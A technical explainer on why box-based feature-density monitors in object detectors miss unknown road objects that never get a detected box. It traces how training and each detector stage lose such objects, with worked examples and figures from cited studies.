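# Unknown road objects that box-based density scores never see

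## What does a density score on detected boxes measure, and which objects does it never see?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers choose the classes, called known classes, before training the detector to find them. In a driving system, they are categories such as car, pedestrian and traffic sign. An object that belongs to none of the known classes is an unknown object, and the detector has no name for it. Roads have many unknown objects, such as mattresses that fell off lorries, shed tyres and deer.

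A detector can assign a known class to an unknown object with high confidence. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a deer that a detector reported as a pedestrian. Because the confidence does not expose this kind of error, researchers have built monitors that use the network's internal activity instead. One common type computes a feature-density score for every box the detector reports, which measures how typical the features inside that box are of the training data. The monitor raises an alarm when the features are too unusual.

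A density score applies to a box the detector has predicted. Du and colleagues define the task as deciding, given an image and a predicted object, whether that object belongs to a known class. If the detector predicts nothing where an unknown object lies, that object gets no score, however good the density estimate is.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the two-stage detector of that name, which much of the work on unknown objects still uses. An example input is a photograph of a road with a car, a pedestrian and a loose tyre in the lane.

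The first layers, known as the backbone, turn the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the grid has about 60 by 40 positions, and the vector at each position summarises a patch of the image and its surroundings. The backbone processes the whole image, so the patch with the tyre gets features just as the patch with the car does.

A small network called the region proposal network (RPN) then slides over the grid. At every position it uses nine reference rectangles, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 for the image. For each anchor it outputs a correction to the rectangle's position and shape, and an objectness score. Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership of a set of object classes, as against background. This is narrower than the name suggests, because it doesn't cover objects of every class, and the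 difference matters a good deal for the tyre.

Many of the 20,000 rectangles cover the same thing, so the next step removes duplicates. The overlap of two rectangles is their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If it exceeds 0.7, only the rectangle with the higher objectness stays. About 2,000 proposals remain, and in their main tests Ren and colleagues passed the 300 with the highest objectness to the second stage.

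The second stage crops the features inside each proposal to a fixed size and divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes and a background class, which stands for "no object of a known class here". It also adjusts the rectangle once more. The detector then keeps a box only if the probability of its best known class reaches a set value, the confidence threshold. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, used 0.40 for a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, and 0.57 for one trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. They chose each value to give the best balance of misses and false detections on known objects, without using unknown objects. The boxes that remain after a last round of duplicate removal are the detected boxes.

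Suppose the tyre's region reached the second stage, which gave it 0.80 for background, 0.12 for car and 0.08 across the other classes. Car is the highest-scoring known class, but its score is below the 0.40 threshold, so the detector discards the region. The first stage could also have discarded it for low objectness.

One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and YOLOv8 skip the proposals and directly classify candidate boxes all over the image. Transformer detectors such as Deformable DETR and RT-DETR start from a set of internal vectors called queries, each of which yields a box and its class scores. The term candidate box covers anything the detector considers before filtering, including proposals, anchors and queries. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) report that detectors usually make about 1,000 raw predictions per image. In every design they tested, a confidence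 threshold reduces this number, and Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 then remove duplicates.

The detector's design also determines whether a feature-density score is possible. Montoya and colleagues found no feature vector in YOLOv8 that they could link to a single predicted object, so for that detector they could test only scores computed from the class outputs. Deformable DETR has no proposals to crop, so Lee and colleagues cropped the backbone features inside its final output boxes.

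### The distance to the nearest class

The best-known feature-density score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a class mean in units of that class's spread. Preparing it takes one pass over training data. The engineer runs the detector on images of known objects, collects a feature vector z for each detected box, and sorts the vectors by class. Each class c gets a mean vector μ_c. All classes together get one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. For a new box the score is

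D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

the squared distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where known objects vary a lot and magnifies them where known objects hardly vary. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance Σ, the logarithm of the density at z under class c is a constant minus half the squared distance to μ_c. A large distance then means a low density, hence the name.

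In a toy example with two features, the car class has mean (4, 1), variance 1 in the first feature, variance 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. A new box with features (5, 3) differs from the mean by 1 and 2, so its squared distance is 1²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 17. If car features are Gaussian, 95% of cars have a squared distance below 5.99, so a threshold of 5.99 flags this box. A box at (6, 1) is nearly as far from the mean in plain distance (2 against about 2.24), but it passes with a squared distance of 4 because it differs only in the feature that varies more among cars. If we add a pedestrian class with mean (1, 4) and the same covariance, the squared distance from (5, 3) to that mean is 16 + 4 = 20, so car remains the nearest class and the score stays at 17.

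Real feature vectors are much longer (2,048 numbers in the layer that Lee and colleagues read) and are not neatly Gaussian, so practitioners seldom trust a figure like 5.99 from a table. Instead, they set the limit using known objects, typically so that 95% of them pass. Lee and colleagues rank each new box only among known boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image, because both factors affect the distances of ordinary known objects. In one of their examples, Faster R-CNN reported a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96. On a scale from 0 for the most unusual to 1 for the most typical, the giraffe's box ranked at 0.002 and a real horse at 0.92. With the alarm at 0.05, the monitor catches the giraffe, but it missed a zebra that resembles a horse in another image.

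The score measures how closely a box resembles the boxes that known objects produced in training. It does not measure danger, and even an ordinary car can be flagged as unknown. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of boxes from known objects, a frame with twenty such boxes gives one false alarm on average.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, to each known class. They used the raw class scores that the detector computes before turning them into probabilities, whereas later work mostly uses earlier features. They also added a training term that pulled each class towards a fixed centre. A detection with low likelihood under every mixture was treated as suspect. Their opening example is a Faster R-CNN that reported sheep as cows and horses with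 confidences of 90% and more. They tested the method on a version of PASCAL VOC with five classes held out of training, and set the threshold so that 5% of the misclassified unknown objects were accepted. The mixtures then kept 70.2% of the correct detections, against 55.0% for the best rival method, an ensemble of five detectors. An error was counted only when a detection overlapped an unknown object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and gave it a known class, so unknown objects that got no detection were not included in these results.

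### Misclassified or ignored

A detector can therefore either misclassify an unknown object or ignore it, and Montoya and colleagues count the two cases separately. A misclassified object, such as the giraffe, overlaps a detected box of a known class with an IoU of at least 0.5. An ignored object has no such box.

The density score is meant to handle the first case, in which the detector draws a box around an unknown object but misclassifies it. The monitor uses the box to select features and compares them with the class means. A better density estimate may catch an object that a poor one misses.

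The detector draws no box around the ignored object, so there is no z to put into the formula. The backbone computed features for the patch of road where the tyre lies, and those features may be very unlike anything in training, but the monitor only crops features inside detected boxes. In the example image, it scores the car and the pedestrian. Both scores are typical, so it raises no alarm. Its output would be the same if the lane were clear. The log has no entry for the tyre, so an engineer who reads it afterwards has no low score to learn from.

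However, a feature vector in a deep layer responds to more of the image than the box it comes from, as Lee and colleagues note of their own score, so a tyre right next to the car could in principle change the car's score slightly. If that set off an alarm, the alarm would point to the car, not the tyre.

Montoya and colleagues say that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misclassifying it. When the detector ignores a tyre, it gives the rest of the system nothing to brake for. When it reports a deer as a pedestrian, the obstacle is at least in the right place, and braking for it is about the right response. But a wrong class can also lead to a wrong prediction of how the object will move, so their claim is safer than saying that overlooking an object is worse.

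### The ceiling on what the score can catch

Simple bookkeeping shows how much the ignored objects cost. Let an evaluation contain N labelled unknown objects. Of these, B have a detected box that overlaps them sufficiently, and the monitor flags F of the B. The share of all unknown objects that the monitor flags is F/N, and

F/N = (B/N) × (F/B).

B/N is the boxed share and F/B is the flagged share. Researchers call their product unknown recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the system both localises and reports as unknown. Montoya and colleagues define it equivalently as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, and they split the false negatives into misclassified and ignored objects. Because the flagged share cannot exceed 1, unknown recall cannot exceed the boxed share, whatever the density model.

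If a detector boxes 20 of 100 unknown objects and the monitor flags 18 of those 20, the boxed share is 20%, the flagged share is 90%, and unknown recall is 18%. A perfect density estimate would flag all 20 and raise unknown recall to only 20%, because the other 80 objects have no box to score. From this starting point, raising the flagged share by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to unknown recall, while raising the boxed share by one point adds 0.9.

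Research on density scores has focused almost entirely on the flagged share. Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC on PASCAL VOC from 58.5 to 93.0 by reading an earlier layer and ranking boxes by size and border contact. (AUROC is the probability, here in percent, that a random known-object box gets a more typical score than a random unknown-object box; 50 is chance.) On BDD100K, with 95% of known boxes accepted, their score flagged about 76% of the boxes in one set of images without known objects and 86% in another. These percentages count boxes rather than labelled objects, so they only approximate a flagged share, but they suggest that the 0.9 in the example is plausible. Lee and colleagues list as an advantage that their method leaves the detector and its detections unchanged. This preserves accuracy on known classes, but it also leaves the boxed share unchanged. Montoya and colleagues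 found that most unknown objects had no box.

Montoya and colleagues point out that a lower confidence threshold would give the monitor more candidate boxes and might let it find more unknown objects. But the added boxes are the ones the detector was least sure of, and the density score may separate them less well, so the flagged share could fall. If the boxed share doubled from 20% to 40% while the flagged share fell from 0.9 to 0.6, unknown recall would rise from 18% to 24%, compared with 36% if the flagged share stayed at 0.9.

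## Why does training teach a detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background?

A detector learns from its training labels how to score regions that hold no known object, and whether it draws a box around an unknown object depends on those scores. To train a driving detector, people draw a box around every car, pedestrian and traffic sign in tens of thousands of images and leave everything else unlabelled. A wooden crate at the kerb in one of these images gets no box, so the training code cannot tell it from bare asphalt.

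### How training labels a region

In Ren and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network (RPN) learns from anchors labeled by their overlap (IoU) with annotated boxes. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with some annotated box. Any other anchor is a negative example if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors are not used in training. An anchor that fits an unannotated crate perfectly is therefore a negative example if it doesn't overlap the annotated box of another object, such as a car.

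Most anchors in an image are negative and would outweigh the positives if all were used. The code instead samples 256 anchors per image at random, at most half of them positive, and fills any shortfall with negatives. An image with two cars may yield 20 positives and 236 negatives. Any one anchor on the crate is seldom sampled, but several anchors cover the crate and training passes over the image many times, so some of them are likely to be sampled eventually.

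The second stage follows a rule from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), the detector that Ren and colleagues extended. Girshick drew 64 proposals per image. A quarter of them had an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box and took that box's class. The rest had a best IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 and were labeled "background". Girshick describes the lower limit of 0.1 as a way of finding harder examples, but it also keeps proposals on the crate out of the sample when the crate stands alone, because their IoU with every annotated box is 0. If the crate leans against a parked car, a proposal on it may have an IoU of 0.15 with the car's box and become a background example.

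Some later versions drop this limit. *What leads to generalization of object proposals?* (Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan, 2020) describes a Faster R-CNN that draws its negatives at random from proposals that touch no annotated box, so even an unannotated crate standing alone can become a background example.

### The loss on the background output

The second stage derives a region's probabilities from raw outputs, s_k for every known class k and s_0 for background:

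p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The classification loss for a region with label u is −log p_u, so the loss for a background region is −log p_0. Its derivative is p_0 − 1 with respect to the background output and p_k with respect to the output of each known class k.

Suppose the detector gives the crate's region probabilities of 0.60 for background, 0.25 for car, 0.10 for pedestrian and 0.05 for traffic sign. The loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51. The loss's derivative is −0.40 for the background output and 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for the other three. Training moves each output against its derivative, so the background output rises and the others fall. A step of size 1 on these outputs would raise the background probability to 0.73, lower car to 0.16 and reduce the loss to 0.32. The real step is far smaller, and it changes weights that all regions in all images share. Training therefore also pushes the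 scores of objects with features like the crate's, such as a suitcase in the road, towards background, even if no training image contains a suitcase.

A patch of asphalt that already has a background probability of 0.99 gives a derivative of only −0.01, so the crate's derivative is forty times as large. The same holds in the RPN, where the derivative for a negative anchor equals its objectness score. In both cases, the regions labeled background that look most like objects have the strongest effect on training.

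Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured how unevenly anchors contribute to the gradient that lowers objectness. They took detectors trained on the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on 185 images with a new list of 22 classes. They then selected the anchors that matched no annotation but that the original detector had scored 0.5 or higher for objectness. These made up between 0.08% and 0.39% of all anchors but supplied 37% to 67% of that gradient. Some of them may lie on annotated objects, right beside the matched anchor, so the share due to unlabelled objects could be lower.

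### One-stage and transformer detectors

RetinaNet has neither a sampling step nor a background output. It gives each class its own probability, and a region without an annotated object has a target of 0 for every class. RetinaNet uses the focal loss to keep the many easy negatives from dominating training. For a negative region with probability p for some class, the ordinary loss is −log(1 − p), and the focal loss usually multiplies this by p² and a constant. Leaving out the constant, this reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.08 for an unannotated crate with p = 0.40 for car, and from 0.01 to 0.000001 for a patch of asphalt with p = 0.01. The crate's loss is about 50 times the asphalt's under the ordinary loss and about 80,000 times under the focal loss.

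Wang and colleagues think the focal loss makes RetinaNet worse at finding new kinds of object by giving more weight to unlabelled objects in the background. They trained RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on 70 COCO classes and tested both on ten held-out classes. They measured average recall, the share of objects that a detector's best 100 boxes cover, averaged over several overlap limits. RetinaNet trailed Faster R-CNN by 2.4 points on the trained classes and by 3.5 points on the held-out ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Wang and colleagues removed the training images that contained held-out classes, so any unlabelled objects that the focal loss weighted up were of other kinds.

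Training a transformer detector pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *UN-DETR*. In DETR, the first detector of this type, every unpaired query learns to choose an extra output named "no object", which serves as the background class. Deformable DETR has no such output and trains unpaired queries towards 0 for every class, as RetinaNet does with its negative regions. If an image has three annotated objects and the detector has 300 queries, training teaches 297 of them to report nothing, and one of those may cover the crate. Liu and colleagues note that even methods designed to find unknown objects often mistake them for background.

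### Objects without labels and objects never seen

The crate was in the training images, but nobody had drawn a box around it, so it became a background example. A mattress may not have appeared in any training image. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) calls classes like crates "known unknowns" and classes like mattresses "unknown unknowns", and argues that nobody can train a detector to reject classes missing from its data.

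Training directly pushes the detector to treat the unlabelled crate as background. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) makes the same point about unlabelled objects in general, which a detector explicitly learns as background. The mattress produces no gradient, so its scores depend on what the detector learned about other things. The detector may classify it as background because it shares features with crates and tarpaulins, or it may classify it as a truck. Leaving unlabelled objects out of the loss would stop training from pushing the crate towards background, but it would teach the detector nothing new about the mattress.

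In a real dataset it is hard to tell which case applies because only known classes are annotated and nobody has a list of what else is in the images. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a category of mixed unknowns.

### When the background class fails to reject

Detectors sometimes mistake unknown objects for known ones instead of treating them as background. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained only on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, which include cows and horses but not elephants, on images containing objects from other classes. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with confidence 0.96 and a horse with 0.93 in a photograph of elephants. RetinaNet reported a cow with confidence 0.77. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that a background class cannot be relied on to reject unknown objects, since no dataset can contain examples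 of all the classes it would have to cover.

They also proposed a measure of the damage, the wilderness impact. It is the detector's precision on images of known objects divided by its precision after the tester adds images with unknown objects, minus 1. If the added images lower precision from 0.80 to 0.64, the wilderness impact is 0.80/0.64 − 1 = 0.25. As *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out, a detector that assigned every unknown object to background would get the best possible value. The measure rises only when the detector mistakes unknown objects for known ones, so ignoring them does not affect it.

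Whether a detector misclassifies or ignores an unknown object depends on how its raw outputs for the known classes compare with its raw output for background. Detectors with a background class can keep a box even when background is more probable than any known class, because they threshold each known class separately. Dhamija and colleagues explain that they do this because background can outscore the correct class even on a known object. A region with 0.55 for background and 0.42 for car is therefore detected as a car when the threshold is 0.40. If the other classes have almost no probability, this happens whenever the raw car output is less than 0.41 below the background output, since log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. For the elephant with 0.96 for cow, the raw cow output was more than 3 above the background output.

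An object that resembles a known class raises that class's output, and one that resembles things labelled as background in training raises the background output. The outputs for an object that resembles neither are harder to predict, because training constrains them only where it has examples. Dhamija and colleagues say that neither a background class nor separate class probabilities limit the risk far from the training data. Suppose a simple detector computes its cow output as 2z − 4 from a single feature z. A typical cow with z = 3 gets 2, but a strange object with z = 6 gets 8, far higher than any cow in training.

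Resemblance seems to explain many of the errors. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC that labelled a zebra as a horse with high confidence. Montoya and colleagues tested this more systematically by sorting unknown objects by their similarity to the PASCAL VOC classes. Their near group included foxes, zebras, laptops and beds, which resemble known classes such as dogs, horses, televisions and couches. The detectors localised near objects more easily than far ones but also mistook them for known classes more often.

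The same pattern appears when the known classes come from driving. On the older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues set out to repair, a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC detected nothing in 27% of the test images from OpenImages, another large photograph collection, and in 36% of those from COCO. For a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, whose images are less similar to the test images, the figures were 59% and 45%. The two detectors also differ in their class lists and confidence thresholds. Some test images contained people and other known objects, so the figures are a rough guide to how often a detector ignores unknown objects.

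This is a problem for a feature-density score. Near objects tend to get a box, but the score can miss them, as it did with one zebra in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A far object would probably have unusual features that the score could easily flag, but it is less likely to get a box.

### How far proposals reach beyond the known classes

Some evidence suggests that training can also help a detector find unfamiliar objects. The RPN has a single objectness output for all classes, so it learns what cars, pedestrians and signs have in common, and some of that also applies to a crate. Researchers who built proposal methods before the RPN relied on this kind of generalization. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) describes the key assumption that a method trained on enough categories will also find others. For example, training on cats and dogs might help it find other animals.

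Early tests partly supported it. *DeepProposal* (2015) reports a method that covered 56% of COCO objects with 1,000 proposals after training on only five classes, and 59% to 60% after training on more. Selective Search, which groups pixels by hand-written rules and learns no classes, covered 63%. *Scale-aware Pixel-wise Object Proposal Networks* (2016), however, found that awareness of classes helped the RPN fit the 20 PASCAL VOC categories but hurt it on unseen ones.

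Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on OpenImages, with 432 classes for training and 50 held out. The RPN reached an average recall of 55.0 on the held-out classes, compared with 60.4 when its training included them. Boxes from the second stage reached 69.4, compared with 76.9. Leaving classes out of training lowered recall by about a tenth, but the loss depended heavily on what remained in the training data. Recall on vehicles fell sharply when Wang and colleagues removed all vehicles from training. Removing all animals did much less harm, which they attributed to the toy animals still in the data. A driving detector with about ten classes, mostly vehicles and people, trains on few objects that resemble a crate or a mattress. Average recall counts any object that one of the best 100 boxes covers, without a confidence threshold, so it measures how many objects the candidate boxes cover,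 not how many the detector reports.

There is other evidence that detectors respond to objects they have no class for. In the YOLO family of one-stage detectors, Dhamija and colleagues found that the objectness score was high for many unknown objects, although its designers had defined it as the probability of a known one. But a standard RPN still misses many unknown objects. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2024) reports a proposal method that, after training on the PASCAL VOC classes, beat the RPN by 18.9 points of average recall on the other COCO classes. *ProCal* (2026) finds that even two-stage detectors that accept new class names as text confuse proposals on unseen objects with background and give them too little confidence.

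The most recent measurements, by Bui and colleagues, suggest that background labels are only part of the explanation. The best 300 proposals from their COCO-trained Faster R-CNN covered 95.1% of the objects outside the new class lists. After further training on a list of 22 classes, coverage fell to 85.1% with one image set and 78.7% with another, although accuracy on the new classes was good. These objects had labels in the original training, so the fall measures what the detector forgot. On 691 categories that the original detectors had never learned, coverage rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points. If the labels simply pushed everything unlabelled into the background, coverage of these categories should have fallen too.

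Bui and colleagues then tested the background explanation. They repeated the further training of Faster R-CNN and of YOLOX, a one-stage detector, but left the high-scoring unmatched anchors out of the objectness loss. Coverage at an IoU of 0.5 improved in all 20 pairs of runs, but this recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the lost coverage, or 1.24 points on average. The second stage of Faster R-CNN still trained its own background class during this test, so it could still learn to classify the objects as background. Both detectors had also trained on labelled examples of these objects before the 185 new images. A driving detector may never have had a label for a crate and may see unlabelled crates in every pass over tens of thousands of images, so the effect there could be much larger.

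## At which step inside the detector is an unknown object lost?

When a detector reports nothing for a crate, it may never have proposed a region there, or it may have put a good box on the crate and then discarded the box. The output is the same, but in the second case the network has already computed a feature vector for the crate. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) identifies which component of Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet failed for each missed object. The study covered only known classes, so the procedure needs a few changes before it can be used on unknown objects such as the crate.

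### Five ways to miss an object

Miller and colleagues count an object as missed if no detection has both the correct class and enough overlap with it. A cow labeled as a horse is therefore a miss, even though the detector draws a box around it. They describe five mechanisms that cause misses.

In the proposal process mechanism, no proposal fits the object. In a two-stage detector, this happens when none of the RPN's corrected anchors fits, or when some fit but score too low on objectness to reach the second stage. In the regressor mechanism, a proposal fits, but the second stage's adjustment moves the box off the object.

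The remaining mechanisms concern the class scores. In background classification, well-placed boxes exist, but no known class reaches the confidence threshold in any of them. In interclass classification, a wrong known class reaches the threshold but the correct one does not. In classifier calibration, a well-placed box reaches the threshold for the correct class, but duplicate removal discards it and keeps a badly placed box with higher confidence.

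Miller and colleagues leave the backbone off the list because it neither localises nor classifies objects. Poor backbone features can still cause any of the five listed failures, and the miss is then attributed to a later component.

### How the algorithm assigns a miss

The algorithm uses an overlap threshold of 0.5 and a class-score threshold of 0.3. For each missed object, it needs the labelled box and class, all proposals, all refined boxes and all class scores.

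1. Compare every refined box with the object. If at least one has an IoU of 0.5 or more, go to step 2 with the scores of those boxes. If none does, go to step 4.
2. If any of these boxes gives the correct class at least 0.3, the mechanism is classifier calibration, since a correct detection existed and did not reach the output.
3. If any of them gives another known class at least 0.3, the mechanism is interclass classification. Otherwise it is background classification.
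4. Compare the proposals with the object. If one has an IoU of 0.5 or more, the mechanism is the regressor. If none does, it is the proposal process.

The checks run from the end of the detector back to its start, so each miss is assigned to the furthest step that any candidate box for the object reached. If 29 well-placed boxes look like background and one gives a wrong class a score of 0.31, the miss counts as interclass classification. The result also depends on the score threshold. At 0.40, the value Lee and colleagues used for their driving detector, the same miss would count as background classification.

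### Where known objects disappear

Miller and colleagues trained both detectors on COCO and tested them on 4,952 other COCO images and on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs from the internet. The mechanism columns give percentages of the missed objects.

| Images | Detector | Objects missed | Proposal process | Regressor | Background | Interclass | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
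| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 28.8% | 20.0 | 2.5 | 58.2 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| COCO | RetinaNet | 32.7% | 5.9 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| ExDark | Faster R-CNN | 28.4% | 7.1 | 2.3 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| ExDark | RetinaNet | 30.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 20.4 | 12.7 |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the miss rate of Faster R-CNN on COCO is 30.0%.) In all four rows, most of the missed objects had a well-placed box that the classifier labeled as background. Larger backbones made little difference on COCO, where background classification accounted for 58% to 59% of Faster R-CNN's misses with each of three backbones.

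The mix of causes behind missed objects was different in images from robots. In one set, a person turned a book, bottle or cup in front of the humanoid robot iCub. The COCO-trained detectors missed 37.5% (Faster R-CNN) and 48.5% (RetinaNet) of these objects. Interclass classification accounted for about 56% and 64% of these misses, 44.2 and 54.6 percentage points more than on COCO. Miller and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of training images with such viewpoints.

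The other set came from robots searching tunnels and caves in a competition, the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. Both detectors had trained on about 28,000 images the team collected for the purpose, and they missed only about 17% of the objects. Background classification caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Faster R-CNN lost about 17% of all objects this way on COCO and 14% in the tunnels, while losses from the other mechanisms fell much more. A driving detector also trains on images from its own setting, so the tunnel results are probably a better guide to its misses than COCO.

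The detector's output would not have shown this. TIDE, an earlier tool that sorts errors by the output alone, labelled about half of the COCO misses "Missed", which combined failures of the proposal process with objects classified as background. It attributed about another 40% to poor localisation, but the classifier had caused most of those too.

The step at which an object is lost also depends on the kind of object. Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022) ran the same analysis on five datasets in *Why Object Detectors Fail*. Objects lost to the proposal process or the regressor were mostly small, while interclass errors tended to affect larger ones. On COD10K, a collection of camouflaged animals and people, background classification caused a larger share of the misses than on the other datasets. A dark tyre on wet asphalt is arguably closer to these camouflaged objects than to those in a typical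 COCO photograph.

### One thousand proposals or 163,206 anchors

For a 640×480 image, Miller and colleagues give 1,000 proposals for Faster R-CNN and 163,206 anchors for RetinaNet. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which introduced RetinaNet, describes nine anchors at every position of five feature grids. The finest grid has one position for every 8 pixels in each direction, and the spacing doubles with each coarser grid, which gives 57,600 anchors at 640×480. The 163,206 figure fits an image enlarged to about 1088×800 before it enters the network.

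RetinaNet passes every anchor to the classifier, so an object can be lost before classification only if no box fits it. This mainly affects small objects. The smallest anchors cover 32×32 = 1,024 pixels of the enlarged image, so an object of fewer than 512 pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.5 with any anchor, and only the box adjustment can improve the fit. In the original photograph, the limit is roughly 14×14 pixels. With a 60-degree field of view, a half-metre crate is that small at about 20 metres. Cameras with more pixels increase this distance.

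Faster R-CNN filters candidates in the RPN and again in the classifier, and it can lose an object at either step. On COCO, the proposal process accounted for 20.0% of its misses, compared with 5.9% for RetinaNet. How many unfamiliar objects get through the RPN depends on how many proposals it keeps. In *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021), an RPN trained on 60 categories reached an average recall of 49.7 on new categories with 100 proposals and 82.1 with 1,000. For the worst category, the figures were 16.2 and 55.9. *Opening up Open-World Tracking* (2021) reports that 1,000 proposals cover large unknown objects well and small ones much worse. A large crate close to the car therefore probably gets a proposal, and if the detector misses it, it probably does so at a later step.

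Some objects that get no proposal still have a good box lower in the RPN's ranking. Bui and colleagues traced the coverage that detectors lost during further training. At an IoU of 0.5, most of the loss came from candidate boxes that had dropped out of the top 300. At 0.7, about half came from boxes that had moved, and re-ranking could not recover that half.

DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), works with far fewer candidates. It uses a fixed set of queries, 100 for COCO according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). It has no duplicate-removal step, so classifier calibration in the above sense cannot occur. Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors to future work. A small number of queries need not mean poor coverage. RF-DETR, another transformer detector, has no separate objectness score, so Bui and colleagues counted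 all its queries. After further training on the two image sets, the queries still covered 97.2% and 92.6% of the COCO objects outside the new class lists, down from 98.5%, although the detector had earlier been trained with labels for those objects.

### The same checks for an object with no correct class

The checks for the proposal process, the regressor and background classification use only the object's box and the scores of the known classes, so they work for an unknown object such as a crate once someone has drawn a box around it.

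The check for interclass classification means something different for an unknown object such as a crate. Every known class is wrong for the crate, so it counts as a misclassified unknown if any well-placed box reaches the threshold and stays in the output.

The check for classifier calibration doesn't work for unknown objects, because it requires a score for the correct class and the detector has no class for them. A workable replacement is to check whether a well-placed box reached the threshold for any known class but was missing from the output. Duplicate removal or a cap on the number of detections per image can cause this. The adapted procedure also has to start with the detected boxes, to separate misclassified crates from missed ones.

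These percentages do not apply to an unknown object such as a crate, because the classifier had positive training examples of every class that Miller and colleagues tested but has none of crates. If unlabelled crates in the training images have also made the classifier more likely to label such objects as background, the share of background classification should be higher still, but the study did not measure it.

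### A crate followed through Faster R-CNN

All numbers in this example are invented. A wooden crate occupies 60×40 pixels of a 640×480 road image, and the known classes are car, pedestrian and traffic sign.

One anchor measures 80×50 pixels and encloses the crate, so its IoU is 2,400/4,000 = 0.60. The RPN tightens this box to 68×44 pixels, which raises the IoU to 0.80, and gives it an objectness score of 0.35. The box ranks 420th after the RPN removes duplicates. A detector that keeps 1,000 proposals would keep this box, but one that keeps 300, as Ren and colleagues did in their main tests, would lose the crate at this step.

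The second stage shifts the box slightly, bringing its IoU to 0.85. The class probabilities are 0.78 for background, 0.14 for car, 0.05 for pedestrian and 0.03 for traffic sign. No known class reaches 0.3 and no other box fits better, so the detector drops the region. The monitor computes no density score, although the second stage had the crate's feature vector.

Small changes to the example can change the step at which the object is lost. If the second stage, trained on cars, had stretched the only well-placed proposal to 100×56 pixels, the IoU would be 0.43 and the object would be lost at the regressor.

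Suppose instead that the well-placed box had scored 0.34 for car. Without a competing box, it would stay in the output, and the crate would be a misclassified unknown with a density score. But a second, taller box around the crate and its shadow might score 0.41 for car. The two boxes overlap by 0.54, so duplicate removal keeps only the taller one. Its IoU with the crate is 0.48, below the limit of 0.5, so the crate counts as ignored. The monitor still scores the taller box, which contains over 90% of the crate, and might raise an alarm. Counts of ignored objects at this limit can therefore slightly overstate how many objects the density score misses.

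What remains of the crate inside the network depends on where the detector drops it:

| Where the detector loses the crate | What a score could still use |
|---|---|
| No corrected anchor fits | Backbone features for that patch of road, but no box that says where to crop them |
| Objectness too low to become a proposal | A well-placed box from the RPN; the features inside it still have to be cropped |
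| Second stage moves the box away | The feature vector of the well-placed proposal |
| No known class reaches the threshold | A feature vector and a well-placed box |
| Duplicate removal or a cap deletes the box | A feature vector, a well-placed box and a known-class score above the threshold |

RetinaNet predicts the scores of all nine anchors at a grid position from the same features, without cropping features for each box. The crate's position therefore has a feature vector, but that vector does not belong to any one box.

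Miller and colleagues found that the RPN had reliably picked out the object in every miss due to background classification. They suggest treating a region with high objectness and no detection as a warning sign. The finding follows in part from their definitions, since a miss counts as background classification only if a refined box fits the object, and every refined box starts as a proposal. A proposal only needs an objectness score among the top 1,000 in the image, and a list that long has room for many regions of plain road.

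### Unknown objects traced in one detector

*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement on unknown objects, following 15,704 of them through a detector with 20 known classes. The detector starts from randomly placed boxes instead of an RPN and refines them in six stages. In the simplest version, no box reached an IoU of 0.5 for 32.7% of the unknown objects. The other 67.3% had a well-placed box, and the detector gave all of them a known class. Trucks, for example, were labelled as cars in 66% of cases. But this version has neither a background output nor a confidence threshold, so a box gets a known label however low its score. An ordinary detector would ignore many of these objects.

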